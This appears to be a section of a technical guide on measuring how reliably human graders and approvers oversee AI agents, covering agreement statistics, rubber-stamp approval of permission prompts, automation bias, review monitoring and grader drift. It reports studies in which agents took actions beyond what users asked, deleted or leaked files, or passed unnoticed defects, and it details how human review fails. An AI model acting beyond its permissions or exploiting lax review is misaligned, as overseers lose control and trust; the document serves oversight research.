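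Statisticians call high agreement with a low kappa the kappa paradox. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, pairs of scientists judged whether 908 criticisms from human and AI reviews of research papers were correct. They agreed on 85.8%, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. Those figures imply that the scientists judged about 89% of the criticisms correct. Dekoninck and colleagues' judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that more than one of them graded, but only 43% of the corpus was correct. If the judges passed about that share of the proofs, kappa would be about 0.80.

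Kappa is also undefined when both graders pass everything, which is the case that should worry an operator most. p_a and p_e are then both 1, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. AC1 is 1.0 in this case, its highest possible value, even if both graders clicked "correct" without reading. If only one grader passes everything, kappa is exactly 0, however good the other grader is.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, favour AC1 because kappa can mislead when one category dominates. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), in which experts rated 330 AI-written case descriptions, uses AC1 for the same reason. AC1 is a sensible choice for describing how often graders agree overall. But a decision about what an AI system may do depends on whether graders catch rare errors, and AC1 stays high even when they miss them.

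*TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the paradox from an audit of the labels in a dataset of simulated faults. Three raters confirmed the label in 98.1% of 470 verdicts and never rejected one, yet kappa was as low as 0.45 in one session. The paper therefore treats raw agreement as the main evidence that the labels are reliable. But raters who confirmed every label they saw would have produced almost the same figures. The software that created the faults also wrote the labels, so the raters probably had no wrong labels to catch.

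An operator should therefore report the counts of shared passes, shared failures and split verdicts next to any coefficient. Few organisations will have 1,000 double-graded cases. With 50, the careful pair would disagree on about three and the hurried pair on about four, a difference too small to notice. With 200, a 95% interval for kappa would run from roughly 0.65 to 0.89 for the careful pair and from 0.06 to 0.54 for the hurried pair, just enough to tell them apart. Published intervals can also be wide. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated language models' emotional-support replies on three qualities, and the kappa for one quality was 0.40, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

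### Partial verdicts, larger panels and missing verdicts

The formulas above assume two graders and two possible verdicts. If graders can also choose "partial", plain kappa counts a disagreement between "correct" and "partial" as much as one between "correct" and "incorrect". A weighted kappa counts smaller disagreements less.

Agent Intent Protocol gives an example of ten requests, with seven graded correct, two partial and one incorrect. If a stricter colleague marked both partial cases incorrect and agreed on the rest, unweighted kappa would be 0.58. Linear weights give half credit when verdicts are one step apart and raise kappa to 0.74, while quadratic weights give three-quarters credit and raise it to 0.85. The operator should choose the weights in advance and report them. Linear weights suit a gate that awards half a point for partial work. Gwet's AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

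Fleiss' kappa, which pools the agreement of all pairs of graders, is the usual choice for three or more graders. Its standard form needs the same number of verdicts on every case, but different people may grade different cases.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of graders, can give credit for near misses, and can use every case that has at least two verdicts, even if other graders' verdicts are missing. It is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation* notes that Gwet's coefficient can also handle missing verdicts. No coefficient can correct for verdicts that are missing because graders skipped the hard cases. Dekoninck and colleagues let judges abstain from proofs that were too convoluted, so their 90.4% describes only the proofs that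 both judges were willing to mark.

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also become unstable when almost every verdict is the same. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged how chatbots responded over time to a user whose delusions grew. Alpha was negative for four chatbots that stayed at the lowest rating, even though the raters agreed more about those chatbots than about any others.

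### How much people agree when they grade AI output

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes clusters, work much like what Agent Intent Protocol's graders see. Two raters scored ten of the agent's reports on correctness, evidence and the usefulness of the proposed fixes, marking each criterion as fully, partially or not met. They gave the same score in 83.3% of cases and never differed by more than one level. Because about 85% of the scores were "fully met", kappa was only 0.36, while AC1 was 0.81.

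Graders do not always agree more on tasks that seem more objective. In *GTBench* (2026), two experts marked answers to graph-theory problems with a kappa of 0.57, or 0.52 when the models reasoned step by step. Experts who judged AI-written research surveys in *DeepSurvey* (2026) averaged 0.70, and two people who rated an AI counsellor in *PsychAgent* (2026) reached a weighted kappa of 0.675.

The lowest agreement figures come from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute training session. The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30.

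| Study | What people graded | Graders | Exact agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Mathematical proofs, correct or incorrect | Two per shared proof, from a pool of 13 | 90.4% | None reported |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Correctness of criticisms from human and AI reviews | Two per shared paper, from a pool of 45 | 85.8% | κ 0.28, AC1 0.82 |
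| Senja and colleagues | Kubernetes fault reports, three levels | Two | 83.3% | κ 0.36, AC1 0.81 |
| *PsychAgent* | An AI counsellor's work | Two | 74.2% | Weighted κ 0.675 |
| Seegers and colleagues | Causes of truck failures, five levels | Two | 31% | α 0.33 |
| *GTBench* | Graph-theory answers | Two | – | κ 0.52 and 0.57 |
| *DeepSurvey* | AI-written research surveys | Panel of experts | – | Mean κ 0.70, Fleiss' κ 0.66 |
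| *What Users Cannot See* | Emotional-support replies, three qualities | Two | – | Weighted κ 0.40 to 0.80 |
| *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* | Chatbot behaviour, four measures | Four | – | α 0.49 to 0.76 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Mental-health responses, eight scales | Three | – | ICC 0.09 to 0.30, α −0.20 to 0.21 |

The table shows that a panel of qualified people can fall well short of perfect agreement. The coefficients can't be used to rank the studies by the quality of their graders, because a five-point scale gives people more ways to differ than a pass or fail, and each coefficient also depends on how varied the work was.

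Papers often describe kappa values in words, usually on a scale from Landis and Koch (1977) that labels 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that researchers should not apply the labels to AC1, because its values are not comparable with kappa's. Researchers still do, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes the same set of verdicts as "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

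A gate's rules should therefore not require "substantial agreement". An operator can learn more by calculating the agreement value the organisation's own graders would reach at the error rates it can tolerate, as in the careful pair's rows above.

### Graders who agree and are wrong

So far, the hurried graders have made their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that both find the same 90 of the 150 bad pieces plausible and pass them. Their percent agreement rises to 98% and their kappa to 0.87, well above the careful pair's 0.77. Each of them still misses 60% of the bad work, and the agent's score is still 0.93 instead of 0.85.

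Senja and colleagues found cases in which both raters made the same mistake. After the raters had finished, an on-call engineer reviewed the 30 scores and changed nine. The raters had disagreed on five of those nine, but both had chosen "fully met" for the other four. For example, the agent proposed looking for a software image in Amazon's registry, although the image came from Docker Hub. Senja and colleagues conclude that raters with a shared background can miss the same problems.

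Shared information can have the same effect. Partway through the proof-grading project, the judges began to see an automatic summary of possible flaws in each proof. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether this pulled the judges' verdicts towards those of the model that wrote the summaries and found no significant change. But if a summary left out a subtle error, both judges could still have missed it. Agent Intent Protocol's graders also all read the same account from the agent and the same fetched facts.

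This affects any attempt to derive accuracy from agreement. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated each judge's error rate, p, by solving 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives about 5%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate is the same for good and bad proofs. It gives the correct 3.3% for the careful pair, whose error rates on good and bad work are similar. For the hurried pair with independent errors, it gives 4.7% when the true figure is 9.9%. If the two hurried graders make the same mistakes, the estimate drops below 1%. Shared mistakes can also distort statistical models that infer each grader's reliability from patterns of disagreement.

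Low agreement shows that graders are unreliable more strongly than high agreement shows that they are reliable. If two graders give opposite verdicts on the same work under the same rule, at least one of them is wrong. Graders who agree can both be wrong, so the operator still needs someone with different knowledge to check a sample of the agreed cases.

### Disagreement that is not error

Two graders can also disagree because nobody has settled what "correct" means. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate three sources of labelling error. Some cases are ambiguous or hard for everyone. Some graders consistently differ from others, for example because they know more about medicine. Any grader can make mistakes when tired or distracted. Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks in which the true label depends on who is judging.

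Graders usually correct a slip when they look again. An operator can show the grader the step they missed, or give them the same case some weeks later without the earlier verdict. If the verdict changes, the cause was probably inattention. If both graders understand each other's point and keep their verdicts, they are probably applying different standards. The direction of the disagreements also helps distinguish the two causes, because slips by equally careful graders should make each of them the stricter one in some cases. In Seegers and colleagues' study, the stricter engineer accepted nothing that the other had rejected, which suggests a consistent difference in severity.

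The coordinator of Dekoninck and colleagues' study reviewed the judges' disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had missed an error in a proof. Clearer instructions could not have prevented these disagreements. When the cause is carelessness, the remedy is more time for each case, a smaller workload, feedback on missed errors or a different grader.

Jafari and colleagues had psychiatrists rate how clearly a chatbot's responses stated its limits. Alpha on this scale was −0.20. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high mark required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Neither had been careless, but averaging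 their marks would have produced a standard that neither held.

Jafari and colleagues regard such differences as conflicts of values that better measurement cannot remove. They recommend preserving the disagreement when using experts' ratings to train or test an AI system. This is harder with a trust gate, because at any moment an agent either has permission to act or does not. The organisation can still choose a standard openly. For example, both psychiatrists could apply the rule "The response must state that it comes from an AI" in the same way, even if one thought it unnecessary.

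A written rule can settle Agent Intent Protocol's partial cases in the same way. Whoever is responsible for the agent's permissions should decide the rule, and the graders should then mark a new random sample under it. Earlier verdicts on partial cases followed no common standard, so the operator should have graders mark those cases again before combining them with new ones in a score.

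## Detecting approval without review

Two graders who pass everything without reading it agree perfectly, so comparing their verdicts will not expose them. A more direct test is to show people something any attentive reader would refuse and count how many notice.

### A dangerous command in one prompt

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, ran such a test on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. In manual mode, the agent stops before many of its commands and shows a permission prompt, which the user approves or refuses. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports the results.

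Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

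Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

Anthropic tested the same commands on auto mode, a feature that uses an automated check in place of the user's decision. It blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed six that testers had blocked. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that this still leaves 11% of the commands unblocked.

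Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had a commercial reason to show how badly manual review can go. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands or include the rate at which testers refused harmless ones. That rate matters because people sometimes refuse a prompt without reading it closely. In everyday use, Claude Code's users reject 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts about that often, their late-session catch rate of 5% is barely better than refusing 3% of prompts at random.

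It is also unclear how well the testers could judge a command. The post calls them "paid professional testers", while the chart caption that Willison quotes calls them "paid developers". They had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect a change in which testers remained, since those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the quickest clickers from the start. The post does not say whether Anthropic allowed for this.

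### How people approve in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

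A 97% approval rate would be correct if 97% of the commands were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most of them probably are. The company contrasts this rate with how users respond to the plans Claude presents before starting work, 39% of which they reject. This shows that people do push back when they can easily read what is proposed and have an opinion about it. But the 39% figure doesn't show how many commands they should refuse, because a user can reject a sound plan simply to get a different feature.

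Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety software had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a language model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

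None of these figures applies to a person who reads every prompt. In the earlier post, Anthropic said auto mode was not a substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and that someone who already approved each action carefully would arguably be worse off with it.

### From approvals to verdicts

The testers were approving actions in advance, whereas a grader judges finished work. Graders may do better because judging is their task, while a permission prompt interrupts someone trying to do something else. They may also know how the work turned out. But they may do worse because a mistaken diagnosis is usually harder to notice than a dangerous command, which can delete a developer's files within seconds of approval. A grader may never learn that they passed bad work.

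Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested something much closer to grading. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct on tasks it had already finished. They could also say they had insufficient information. Each person saw three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

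| Summary | Wrong answers judged accurately | Right answers judged accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Citations | 52% | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The flowchart row is close to the hurried grader in the worked examples, who catches 40% of incorrect work and passes 99% of correct work. The study's participants were not tired or distracted, and they had good reason to be suspicious because two out of every three answers were wrong. The study was small and each design used different tasks, so the ranking of the designs is only suggestive.

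Programmers who checked an agent's code did about as badly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 cases with usable results.

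These results show that people can pass bad work even when judging it is their main task, but not that graders miss 86% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did. If a grader were that lax (s = 0.99, f = 0.86), an agent with a true accuracy of 0.85 would score about 0.97, enough to meet Agent Intent Protocol's accuracy requirement for its highest level. Whether any working group of graders is that lax is an open question. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and proxy measures, which is true of all the experiments above.

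### Deferring to an answer already on the screen

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

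| Readers | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers and by about 37 even among very experienced ones. These figures do not carry over directly to a clinic, because the suggestions were simulated and a real product that was wrong on 12 scans in 40 might soon lose its users' trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* still considers the experiment strong because it compared each reader with themselves.

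The same experiment also illustrates anchoring, in which seeing an answer pulls a person's own judgement towards it. Anchoring does not require a machine, so a colleague's rating at the top of the page could have had a similar effect. Dratsch's design cannot separate the two explanations. Separating them would require varying who supposedly made the suggestion, or asking some readers to commit to a rating before they saw it.

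In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, the agent's account of its work anchored participants' judgments. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process looked reasonable or similar to what they would have done. One complained that the citations let people check only the sources the agent had chosen. Agent Intent Protocol's dashboard carries a similar risk because it shows graders the agent's reasoning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that reviewers record their own view before they see the recommendation. A grader could, for example, read the cluster's metrics and write down a diagnosis before opening the agent's.

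*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with practising physicians that gives good evidence against wholesale copying of AI output in ordinary practice. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans showed no significant difference either. The comparison of notes included no deliberately wrong assessments, so it does not show what the physicians would have done with one.

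### Missing errors because they are rare

People are more likely to miss things that are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. As an agent improves and its errors become rarer, graders could pass a larger share of them.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results hint that attention can fade quickly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks were not equally hard, although the difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It also concerns how recently people had seen an error, which is related to how rare errors are but not the same.

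*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied the error rate stated to an AI reviewer. The model checked financial figures in 40 drafts against company filings. When its instructions gave the error rate as 3% but the true rate was 30%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average. The paper draws no direct conclusion about people from this test.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people performed much better where errors were common. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required.

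The contrast with Anthropic's 13.6% fits the prevalence effect, since Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. But Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and the average participant finished the study in about 11 minutes. Any of these differences could explain Yan's better result. Participants were also far more willing to approve overreach that looked helpful. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

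### Fatigue and the number of prompts

Either fatigue or habit could explain Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5%. A person who has clicked "approve" 50 times with no ill effect may have stopped reading without being tired.

People can get better at reviewing as a session goes on. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. In the next three, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They did some checking of their own about as often as before (91% of tasks against 92%), but more of those checks exposed the defect, and participants understood the evidence more often. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made the tasks look like a possible trap. Practice may account for some of the gain, but the result is still a reason for operators to tell graders about the errors they missed.

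Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's study. Another group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They faced an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. When the assistant asked them about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything one action at a time. The conditions differed in several ways, and Yan later recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. An operator who cuts the number of prompts should at least check that people read the remaining ones.

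### Prompts that leave out what the reviewer needs

Some reviewers approve actions without judging them because they never see a prompt or because the prompt does not explain the action. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. They counted user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched prompts off or approved everything automatically. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Because the sample includes only reports that people chose to publish, it shows how such failures happen but provides little evidence of how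 often.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to check. Explanations do not reliably help and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

The information a screen emphasises may matter more than the amount it shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared an ordinary log with a screen that organised the same evidence around the consequence of the pending action. People who used the consequence screen approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster, although the sample was too small to estimate the difference in approvals precisely. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had less success with their final design, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall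 accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

A grader cannot make up for a missing fact by trying harder. If Agent Intent Protocol cannot show the grader the independently checked data and the grader cannot find it elsewhere, the grader should leave the request ungraded, because a guess would count as much as any other verdict.

### What a low correction rate can mean

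Suppose that people correct 3% of an agent's output. If the reviewer never corrects good work, then

correction rate = share of errors caught × true error rate

and the same 3% fits very different agents:

| Share of errors that the reviewer catches | True error rate behind a 3% correction rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 22% |
| 5% (the testers after 50 prompts) | 60% |

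The last two rows show how little a correction rate reveals on its own. The agent could even be flawless if the reviewer wrongly corrects 3% of good work. These rows are not estimates of Claude Code's error rate, because the testers' figures come from a single kind of error in an artificial setting.

A falling correction rate is just as ambiguous. If corrections drop from 12% to 3% of tasks, the agent may have cut its error rate from 12% to 3% while the reviewer caught every error. Or it may have kept making errors on 15% of tasks while the reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to 20%. A promotion rule based on corrections, like Weber and Taneja's, would treat the two agents alike, although the second is wrong on about one task in seven.

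Comparing reviewers can help if software assigns the work at random. Suppose one reviewer corrects 16 of 200 drafts and another corrects 2 of 200. The gap is too large to be luck, and the agent cannot be the cause because both reviewers saw the same mix of work. Either the second reviewer is missing errors or the first is correcting things that were right, and someone has to re-read a sample of both sets to find out which. The comparison fails if all the reviewers have become lax. The operator then needs evidence from outside the group, such as later outages, reversed payments or planted cases.

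### Warning signs in the logs

A wrong verdict does not prove that the grader failed to read the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials in which journals planted major errors in papers and sent them to reviewers. In one trial, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors, and short training courses helped only modestly. These reviewers had presumably read at least some of the paper. To tell whether a grader skipped the work or read it and missed the error, an operator has to look at how the grader reached the verdict, which the grading software usually records in part.

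Mitchell and colleagues suggest several patterns to watch for. Their position paper doesn't test these measures, but the experiments above give some idea of how well they might work.

The clearest sign of approval without review is a verdict that arrives faster than anyone could have read the request. At about 250 words a minute, a 500-word request takes two minutes to read, so a run of ten-second verdicts needs an explanation. A more gradual sign is that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Either sign may have an innocent explanation, since practice makes people faster and an engineer who dealt with the incident an hour earlier may already know the answer. Long review times don't prove that requests were read, because a grader who wants to look diligent can leave the page open while doing something else.

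Longer reviews were associated with better results in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But repairing a defect takes time, so finding it probably caused some of the difference. A simple minimum review time would not have caught the failures, because even those reviews lasted nearly six minutes.

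**Time against complexity.** A grader who reads each case should usually take longer on an agent run with 40 steps than on one with four. An operator can check this by plotting each grader's review time against the number of steps or the length of the request. A flat line suggests that the grader looks at the same few things in every case. It can also mean that the grader is an expert who goes straight to the decisive fact, or that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. A grader who knows about the check can fake the expected pattern by waiting longer on long cases.

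Review time can also be misleading. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants spent longer on wrong answers with the flowchart than with citations (an average of 427 seconds versus 294), but judged fewer of those answers accurately.

If a grader's disagreement rate falls from 10% of the work to 1%, the grader may have stopped looking, but the agent may also have improved, or the difficult requests may have gone to someone else. Graders who worry about a low rate can add a few token objections. In Agent Intent Protocol, two needless "partial" verdicts in a window of 50 lower the agent's score by only 0.02 and make the grader look discerning. A minimum quota of rejections would be worse, because it would force graders to fail good work when the agent had made no mistakes. The reasons for the objections are more useful than the rate, because a grader who has examined the work can usually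 name the fact that was wrong.

The software can record whether the grader opened the metrics, screenshots or source files behind a request. Mitchell and colleagues would watch especially for reviewers who stop asking for information as the stakes rise. A grader who opens nothing may still have reviewed the request, either because the main screen already shows the relevant facts or because the grader checked them in another program. A grader can also fake a review by opening each document with one click and not reading it.

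Even people who check sincerely can miss a defect. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. Only 35 tasks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant did not see what it meant. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have. Participants did no extra checks in only six tasks, so a monitor that flagged inactivity would have found at most 6 of the 43 failures.

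An operator can learn more about whether a grader reviewed the work by asking which fact decided the verdict. Mitchell and colleagues suggest short questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" An answer that mentions a specific detail, such as the refund test, is better evidence of review than a record of opened files. Graders may start pasting stock answers, but a colleague can spot these by reading several in a row.

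Asking people how sure they are is much less useful. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. Ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's usual rating. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. Eye movements and heart rate gave no reliable signal. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, so a monitor that rewarded constant activity would have favoured those who missed it.

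For this reason, an operator should compare graders with their own earlier behaviour on similar work, and have someone re-read a sample of the verdicts when the pattern is unusual. Docking pay or cancelling verdicts automatically would teach graders to produce a pattern that looks normal. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this. They also warn that such logs are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to judge performance. Graders should know what the software records and who can see it.

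## Telling grader drift from change in the AI system

An agent's score can change when its graders change, even if the agent performs the same as before. The careful grader gives an agent with a true accuracy of 0.85 an average score of about 0.83. If the hurried grader starts grading half the work in June, the average rises to about 0.88. If the careful grader then leaves, it reaches 0.93.

Anyone who sees a score move has four explanations to consider:

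- The system changed, for example because of a new model or prompt.
- The mix of graders changed, so a stricter or more lenient person now marks more of the work.
- A grader's standard changed, which is grader drift.
- The rubric's meaning changed, because someone rewrote the criteria or the graders now read the same words differently.

An unchanged system's score can also rise or fall when the work gets easier or harder, so an operator needs a record of what kind of work came in.

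### An AI interviewer whose score stood still

Zhang and Esposito try to separate these causes in *Reliability of AI Agents*, a working paper from October 2026. They study Zara, an AI agent in daily use that holds live video job interviews for micro1, a recruitment firm. Between March and August 2026, the firm's graders scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks.

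The rubric had nine parts, including latency, speech pacing, freezes and conversation structure. Each interview's index score was the average of its nine part scores. The paper reports index scores in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Graders also flagged a critical failure when something ruined the interview, such as a dropped session or sound badly out of sync with the picture.

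Grader A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Grader B then joined and took roughly half of each batch. A third grader scored 47 recordings in a single batch.

The raw average rose by just 0.002 SD a month. A manager who saw only that figure would have concluded that months of engineering had achieved nothing.

### Why overlapping graders reveal severity

Zhang and Esposito's model of a single score is:

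score = state of the system in that batch + grader's severity + noise

The severity term is negative for a strict grader. The noise covers everything particular to one interview, including how difficult it was. Averaging over a batch gives:

batch average = state of the system + sum of (each grader's share of the batch × that grader's severity) + noise

On the same batches, grader B scored 0.79 SD lower than grader A. If B scores half of a batch that A would otherwise have scored alone, the average falls by about 0.40 SD (0.5 × 0.79), even if the system hasn't changed. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of 260 recordings (43%), which lowered the average by 0.34 SD. Zhang and Esposito report the same figure. Between 9 May and 10 August, the system's adjusted score rose by 0.48 SD, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 SD, allowing for rounding, because B's scoring lowered it by 0.34 SD.

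The severity gap is measurable only because the two graders overlapped. If A had scored everything until May and B everything afterwards, the drop in the average would have combined the change in the system with the difference in severity, and no amount of data could have separated the two. When both graders score recordings from the same batch, the system is the same for both, so the difference between their averages reflects severity and noise. A's scores in successive batches then show how the system changed, as measured on A's scale.

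An analyst can also compare two graders through a chain of shared batches. If graders A and B share one batch, and B and C share another, the analyst can compare A with C. A grader who never shares a batch with anyone cannot be linked to the others.

Within a batch, the work must go to graders regardless of its difficulty, and each grader's strictness must stay the same over time. If grader B had received the worst recordings, B would have looked strict without being strict.

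Splitting a batch between A and B was enough to compare them, but the comparison is more precise when both graders mark the same cases. If the careful grader and the hurried grader mark separate sets of 200 pieces of work by the 0.85 agent, the 10-point gap between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If both mark the same 200 pieces, and their errors are independent, the standard error falls to about 2.4 points.

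### What the graders had hidden

The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in index scores. Adding the grader's identity raised this to 16.2%. The grader therefore predicted an interview's score far better than the date did, even though the date reflects every change the engineers made to the system.

B was stricter than A in some ways but flagged fewer critical failures, by 2.2 percentage points within the same batches. The index gap was 1.40 SD for latency but only 0.13 SD for conversation structure, and the two graders largely agreed on freezes and on whether sound and picture matched. They differed most on judgements of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. Subtracting one number from all of B's scores would therefore leave the scores for individual parts of the rubric wrong, and the firm could repair the wrong fault.

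After adjustment for the graders, the index rose by 0.53 SD between late March and 10 August. The adjusted rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% to a peak of 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. The peak followed a large software release on 12 April, and the index had improved around the time of that release. An operator who watched only the index would have missed a rise in the failures that matter most.

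### How steady was the gap?

Zhang and Esposito could check the assumption of constant severity only by comparing the two graders batch by batch. B scored lower than A on the index in all nine shared batches, by 0.53 to 0.90 SD. The gap varied more than chance would normally produce, so severity was not strictly constant, but the gap showed no trend. As a second check, they used A's scores alone, which need no adjustment for B. The index then rose by 0.124 SD a month, compared with 0.102 with both graders.

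The gap between the rates at which A and B flagged critical failures was much less steady. B's rate was up to 7.2 points lower than A's in the May and June batches, but from mid-July the two rates were within a point of each other. B may have adopted A's standard for a critical failure. There may also have been too few failures left for them to disagree about.

This ambiguity matters for a trust gate, which usually uses pass or fail verdicts. The hurried grader scores the 0.85 agent 10 points higher than the careful grader does, but a 0.95 agent only 5 points higher, because that agent makes fewer errors. The gap halves although neither grader has changed. An operator should therefore compare graders separately on good and bad work before concluding that their standards have converged.

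### Drift that all the graders share

The method cannot detect drift that all the graders share. If A and B had both relaxed their standards by the same amount, the gap between them would have stayed the same, and the adjusted score would have risen as if the agent had improved. Zhang and Esposito have to assume that this did not happen, which they find plausible because the rubric did not change and the graders stayed in their jobs. The problem is worse before 21 May, when A worked alone and any change in A's standard would look like a change in the agent.

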